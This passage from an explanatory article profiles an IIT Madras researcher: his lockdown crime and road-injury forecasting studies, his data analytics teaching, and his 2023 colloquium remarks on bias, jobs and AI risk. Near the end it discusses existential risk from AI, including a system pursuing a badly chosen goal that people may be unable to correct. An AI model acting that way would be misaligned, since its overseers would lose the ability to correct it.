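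Evidence from elsewhere in India also suggests that the drop in registered domestic violence was misleading. In Tamil Nadu, police registered 1.8 cases a day during the pandemic and 4.5 at other times. Yet Ravindran and Shah (2020) found in *Unintended Consequences of Lockdowns* that domestic violence complaints rose by 0.47 standard deviations in the Indian districts with the strictest lockdowns. (This is the economist Saravana Ravindran, not Sudarsanam's co-author Balaraman Ravindran.) Complaints of rape and sexual assault fell by 0.4 standard deviations, which Ravindran and Shah linked to women spending less time in public places.

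The figures for missing people are harder to interpret. In *Counterfactual analysis of the impact of the first two waves*, registrations were 74% below the forecast in the first complete lockdown and 40% above it once restrictions ended in the second wave. Families may have reported late, or more people may have left home when they could travel again.

### Road deaths and injuries

The road study is mainly about the gap between events and the records of them. In *Relationship between mobility and road traffic injuries during COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), Paramasivan, Subburaj and colleagues used DeepAR to forecast deaths, grievous injuries and minor injuries. "Grievous" is a legal category for serious injuries, which usually require weeks in hospital.

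The researchers reasoned that if hospitals were overwhelmed, grievous injuries would go unrecorded more often than minor injuries or deaths, because minor injuries need only first aid and deaths need only a post-mortem. They also expected a smaller effect in Chennai, which has 7.2 hospitals per 100,000 people, compared with 3.1 in the state as a whole, and about three times as many police officers per person as the state.

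The second complete lockdown fits this prediction well. Recorded deaths were 64% below the forecast in Tamil Nadu and 61% below in Chennai, so the lockdown seems to have affected fatal crashes about equally in both places. Grievous injuries fell by 79% in the state but only 53% in Chennai. Some serious injuries probably went unrecorded, or police recorded them as minor. Others may have become deaths because the victims received no treatment.

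The next period, the partial lockdown of June and July 2021, fits less well. Deaths fell by 45% in the state and 67% in Chennai, although the paper describes the two places as very similar. Traffic must have differed in ways the study did not capture, which makes it harder to attribute the difference in injuries to hospitals and police. One advantage of road data is that victims have more reason to report a crash than a theft, because they need an FIR to make an insurance claim. That incentive is weaker after a hit-and-run, when nobody knows which vehicle or insurer was involved.

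### What the projections assume

A forecast based on earlier years assumes that the old patterns would have continued without the pandemic, so the estimated effect includes anything else that changed at the same time. For instance, Tamil Nadu elected a new government in the spring of 2021, and a model trained on data ending in 2019 can't separate the effect of a change in policing from that of a lockdown.

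Forecasts also become less reliable the further ahead they go. The property-crime model passed a test on 82 days, but its estimate for September 2021 is about 21 months beyond its training data. DeepAR uses each day's forecast as an input for the next, so errors can accumulate. According to the road paper, forecasts about 547 days ahead may be inaccurate. The 80% fall in theft, measured within four months of the end of training, is therefore much more reliable than the 56% rise in robbery.

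One of the project's original aims was to separate the effect of fear of the disease from that of the restrictions, but subtraction cannot do this either. Comparing the waves helps a little. Average daily COVID-19 deaths rose from 34 in the first wave to 153 in the second, yet people moved around more in the second. Fear of death alone therefore did not determine movement, though people may also have grown used to the danger or felt safer after vaccination.

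The property-crime paper recommends its neural network to police as a forecasting tool. In IIT Madras' *Mobility Matters*, A. Amalraj, a senior Tamil Nadu police officer, said the violence study would help police plan for emergencies. But a model trained on FIRs predicts registered crime. If a station often turns women away, the model will predict few crimes against women there, an example of the bias in data that Sudarsanam has discussed in public. The COVID-19 papers use machine learning to study society. Research on the social effects of AI would instead examine, for example, whether police who relied on these forecasts would treat some neighbourhoods unfairly.

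### Taxis and loan repayments

Sudarsanam has also applied machine learning to commercial problems. IIT Madras lists two papers on taxis, one about a profitable market mechanism for platforms that connect drivers with passengers. The other, *Inferring customer occupancy status in for-hire vehicles using PU Learning*, is about working out whether a vehicle is carrying a customer. PU learning trains a model on some positive examples and others with no label, which would suit records that confirm only some of the occupied trips. Two more papers group borrowers by their loan repayments using hidden Markov models, which assume that visible events depend on a changing state that nobody observes directly. One paper's title includes the phrase "Financial Behavior and Intent to Repay", and a missed payment might reflect either a temporary shortage of money or an unwillingness to pay.

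## Teaching and public remarks on AI

Sudarsanam has taught many of the methods he uses in his research to a much wider audience. His best-documented course is Introduction to Data Analytics, which he taught with Balaraman Ravindran on NPTEL, India's public platform for university courses.

### Introduction to Data Analytics

Sudarsanam and Ravindran built the course around four kinds of analysis. A delivery company, for example, could use descriptive analytics to find its average delivery time and inferential analytics to help judge whether one depot is really slower than another or just had a bad week. It could use predictive analytics to estimate how long tomorrow's deliveries will take and prescriptive analytics to decide which route to try next.

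According to NPTEL's *Introduction to Data Analytics*, students spent the first three weeks of the eight-week course on statistics, from averages and probability distributions to hypothesis tests and regression. They started machine learning in the fourth week and studied decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks over the next two. The seventh week covered clustering, which groups similar cases without labels, and association rules, which find things that often occur together, such as products in a shopping basket. In the last week, students studied designed experiments, active learning and reinforcement learning.

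The eighth and final week is the closest to Sudarsanam's own research. Until then, students mostly analyse data that someone has already collected. In the final week they learn to create data by choosing which trial to run or which example to label, the same problem he studies in his papers on experiments and bandits. Only four of the 47 recorded lectures that IIT Madras lists are on these subjects, and one is on deep learning.

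Students needed only school-level linear algebra and calculus, though the teachers also recommended some probability, statistics and programming. Each week had 150 minutes of lectures and one assignment. The final exam was optional and cost about 1,000 rupees in 2015. In the 2017 run, the exam counted for 75% of the final score and the best six of eight assignments for the rest, and students needed at least 40% overall for a certificate.

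The 2015 run had 7,161 enrolments. NPTEL showed 3,574 for the 2016 run, from 18 July to 9 September, and 7,860 for 2017, for a total of 18,595. These figures come from counters of students who had "enrolled already", possibly at different stages of registration, so the lower 2016 figure may not mean that interest fell. They also measure sign-ups rather than completions.

### Machine Learning for Industry Professionals

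Ten years after the first NPTEL run, Sudarsanam was teaching similar material to managers. The executive course in IIT Madras' *Machine Learning For Industry Professionals* was scheduled for 22 August to 25 October 2025. It combined 24 hours of recorded video with 16 hours of live classes and cost 82,600 rupees including tax. IIT Madras aimed it at technical or semi-technical managers with about eight years of experience who led, or wanted to lead, machine learning engineers. They did not need to know how to code, and the teachers planned to keep the mathematics light.

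Sudarsanam taught two of the eight modules, both on supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples with known answers. The first covered regression, which predicts a number such as a house price, and the second covered classification, which predicts a category such as spam. Both modules overlap heavily with the middle weeks of the NPTEL course.

He also taught the trade-off between bias and variance. A model that is too simple misses real patterns (bias), while one that is too flexible fits random variation in its training data (variance). Bias here does not mean unfairness towards a group of people. The last module, on generative and responsible AI, covered that kind of unfairness, along with false statements by chatbots, data leaks and deepfakes. Ravindran taught that module, so it is not evidence of Sudarsanam's opinions.

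### The colloquium at the Asian College of Journalism

The main source for those opinions is a talk he gave at a one-day colloquium, "Science, Technology, Policy and Society", which the Asian College of Journalism in Chennai appears to have hosted. The college's chairman, Sashi Kumar, moderated the opening session. Sudarsanam spoke after the cancer researcher T. Rajkumar in the third session, which was moderated by Jai Asundi, head of the policy research centre CSTEP.

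Jyothsna's live log, in *Session 1*, is dated Friday 17 February, with no year. The year must be 2023. According to Bakshi, in *Colloquium on Science, Technology, Policy and Society*, a speaker in the final session discussed ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Since then, 17 February has fallen on a Friday only in 2023.

In *Emerging Technologies*, Nair posted notes on Sudarsanam's talk and answers over about an hour. Most of the notes are paraphrase, and some are unreliable. For example, Nair reports him saying that reinforcement learning happens in a "supervised environment", although reinforcement and supervised learning are normally separate categories and Sudarsanam had taught them separately for years. Even the quotations may not be exact, since Nair was typing while Sudarsanam spoke.

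Sudarsanam began by defining AI as an umbrella term for making machines behave intelligently, and machine learning as the part of it that learns from data. He traced the field to the mid-1950s and thought the move to digital platforms was the most important reason for its boom, presumably because people using them produce so much data. He also related AI to journalism through natural language processing and generative models.

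### People, bias and energy use

Sudarsanam said that humans play an important part in AI and used the phrase "human in the loop", which usually means that a person supplies, checks or corrects some of a system's work. Earlier in the talk he had asked where the labels "spam" and "not spam" come from. Often a person has to provide them. He also asked whether AI could be made safer and whether it could compensate when a human misses something.

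An audience member asked about male bias in AI. Sudarsanam seems to have pointed to material from the web as one source, and he said research on reducing bias was still in progress. He said AI should not perpetuate bias, but that it was hard to say AI could get rid of it, because bias is "present both in the data and in the human component".

This fits his research on people who label data by rules of thumb, and it complicates the case for having people check a model's decisions. If a loan officer wrongly distrusts applicants from one neighbourhood, that officer's checks could put the prejudice back into the decisions. Checking helps most when the person's mistakes differ from the model's. The notes do not record whether Sudarsanam made this connection.

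Nair wrote that Sudarsanam cited "the moving train example" when discussing ethical dilemmas. This is almost certainly the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Sudarsanam called such questions philosophical and added, "From a utilitarian perspective, it is safer and better." The notes do not make clear what "it" was, but he may have meant that a self-driving car is worth having if it causes fewer deaths overall, even if philosophers never agree on what it should do in a rare dilemma.

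He was more critical of AI's effect on the environment. He said that "data farms", or data centres, have a huge carbon footprint, and he seems to have doubted that the economic benefits of AI would lead to sustainability. He blamed this on capitalism, which suggests he thought companies had too little financial reason to cut emissions on their own. Nair recorded no figures and no proposed remedy.

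Asundi asked how AI could improve Indian society. Sudarsanam gave classroom education as an example and said that AI could govern test-taking. That could mean setting questions, watching for cheating or marking answers. Automating the marking would save the most work in a course with thousands of students, but a biased model could also do the most damage there.

### Whether automation creates more jobs than it removes

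Sudarsanam accepted that any automation takes away jobs. According to Nair, he also believed that any automation has created more jobs than it has taken away.

The usual argument for this view is historical. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists craftsmen, farm labourers, factory workers and clerks among those whose work machines replaced or changed. Total employment generally kept growing, because machines made goods cheaper, so people bought more of them, and new industries needed workers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

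That figure shows how much work changes, but not that automation created more jobs than it destroyed. A web designer may have a new title but do work that would once have gone to a print designer, and population growth also raises total employment. The history therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Nair reported. Employment has grown across many waves of automation, but individual technologies may have removed more jobs than they created.

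The main reply is that AI may break the pattern. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* uses a framework from the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which machines displace people from some tasks while new tasks appear in which people have an advantage. Employment depends on the balance between the two. Earlier machines left people with most of the thinking, so there was usually other work for them. If AI can also learn the new tasks quickly and cheaply, fewer of them will go to people.

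The timing of new jobs also matters. Suppose software replaces 100 clerks and the savings eventually create 110 jobs, but only 30 of those exist after three years. Sudarsanam's claim would eventually be true, but at that point 70 fewer people would have work, and the clerks might not qualify for the new jobs. Shubashree Desikan, an editor at an IIT Madras magazine, said later that day that many people would probably lose their jobs and that there was little discussion of which jobs AI would affect most, Bakshi reported.

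AI may be affecting young workers first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among experienced workers stayed stable.

The evidence from 2026 does not settle the matter. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates that summer, but *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. In India, *AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 651 people at IT firms with support from OpenAI, found slower hiring, especially at entry level, while total employment in the sector kept growing.

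So far this is closer to Sudarsanam's view than to predictions of mass unemployment. But if companies were starting to need fewer people, slower hiring would probably be the first sign, and a few years of data cannot show whether enough new work will follow.

### The comparison with overpopulation on Mars

When asked about AI taking over human existence, Sudarsanam said work on AI and consciousness was at a very early stage. A minute later, Nair quoted him again: "It is like preventing overpopulation in Mars without getting there." Nair did not say what "it" referred to, but the remark most likely continued the same answer.

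The comparison was already well known from Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng saw no realistic path from the AI of the time to the disasters people feared. In a longer quotation in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), he said that overpopulation might become a serious problem on Mars hundreds of years from now, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng also thought job losses were a more realistic worry than killer robots.

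The joke has a reasonable argument behind it. Researchers have limited time, and if nobody knows what a dangerous AI would look like, they may spend years on safeguards for the wrong design. Bias and carbon emissions, which Sudarsanam discussed in the same session, were already causing harm.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Ng's version of the comparison in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arise. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

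Russell also thought the comparison was false. It sounds convincing partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments are spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He suggested a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe, drink or eat.

The asteroid example also has a weakness, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and nobody can do the same for AI. But uncertainty about the date is a poor reason to wait, since the problem could arrive early. Ng's argument works best if dangerous AI is centuries away, and that has become harder to believe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in one software engineering test in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Coding skill does not by itself make a system dangerous, but such rapid progress leaves less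 time to prepare.

A separate answer to Sudarsanam's point about consciousness comes from Dafoe and Russell (2016), who wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the danger need not come from a conscious machine. It could come from a system that pursues a badly chosen goal more cleverly than the people who set it. The bandit algorithms in Sudarsanam's research show the basic problem on a harmless scale. An algorithm that chooses advertisements by the number of clicks will favour a misleading one if it gets the most clicks, even though the algorithm has no awareness. It is harder to know whether people could still correct a much more capable system.

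The worry is also common among specialists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 statement, signed by many leading experts, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures don't prove the danger is real, but they make it hard to dismiss the worry as one held only by people who don't understand the technology.

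Sudarsanam spoke less than three months after ChatGPT's release, and the statement came out later that year. No later public comment by him on jobs or the risks of advanced AI seems to be available, so his present view is unknown.
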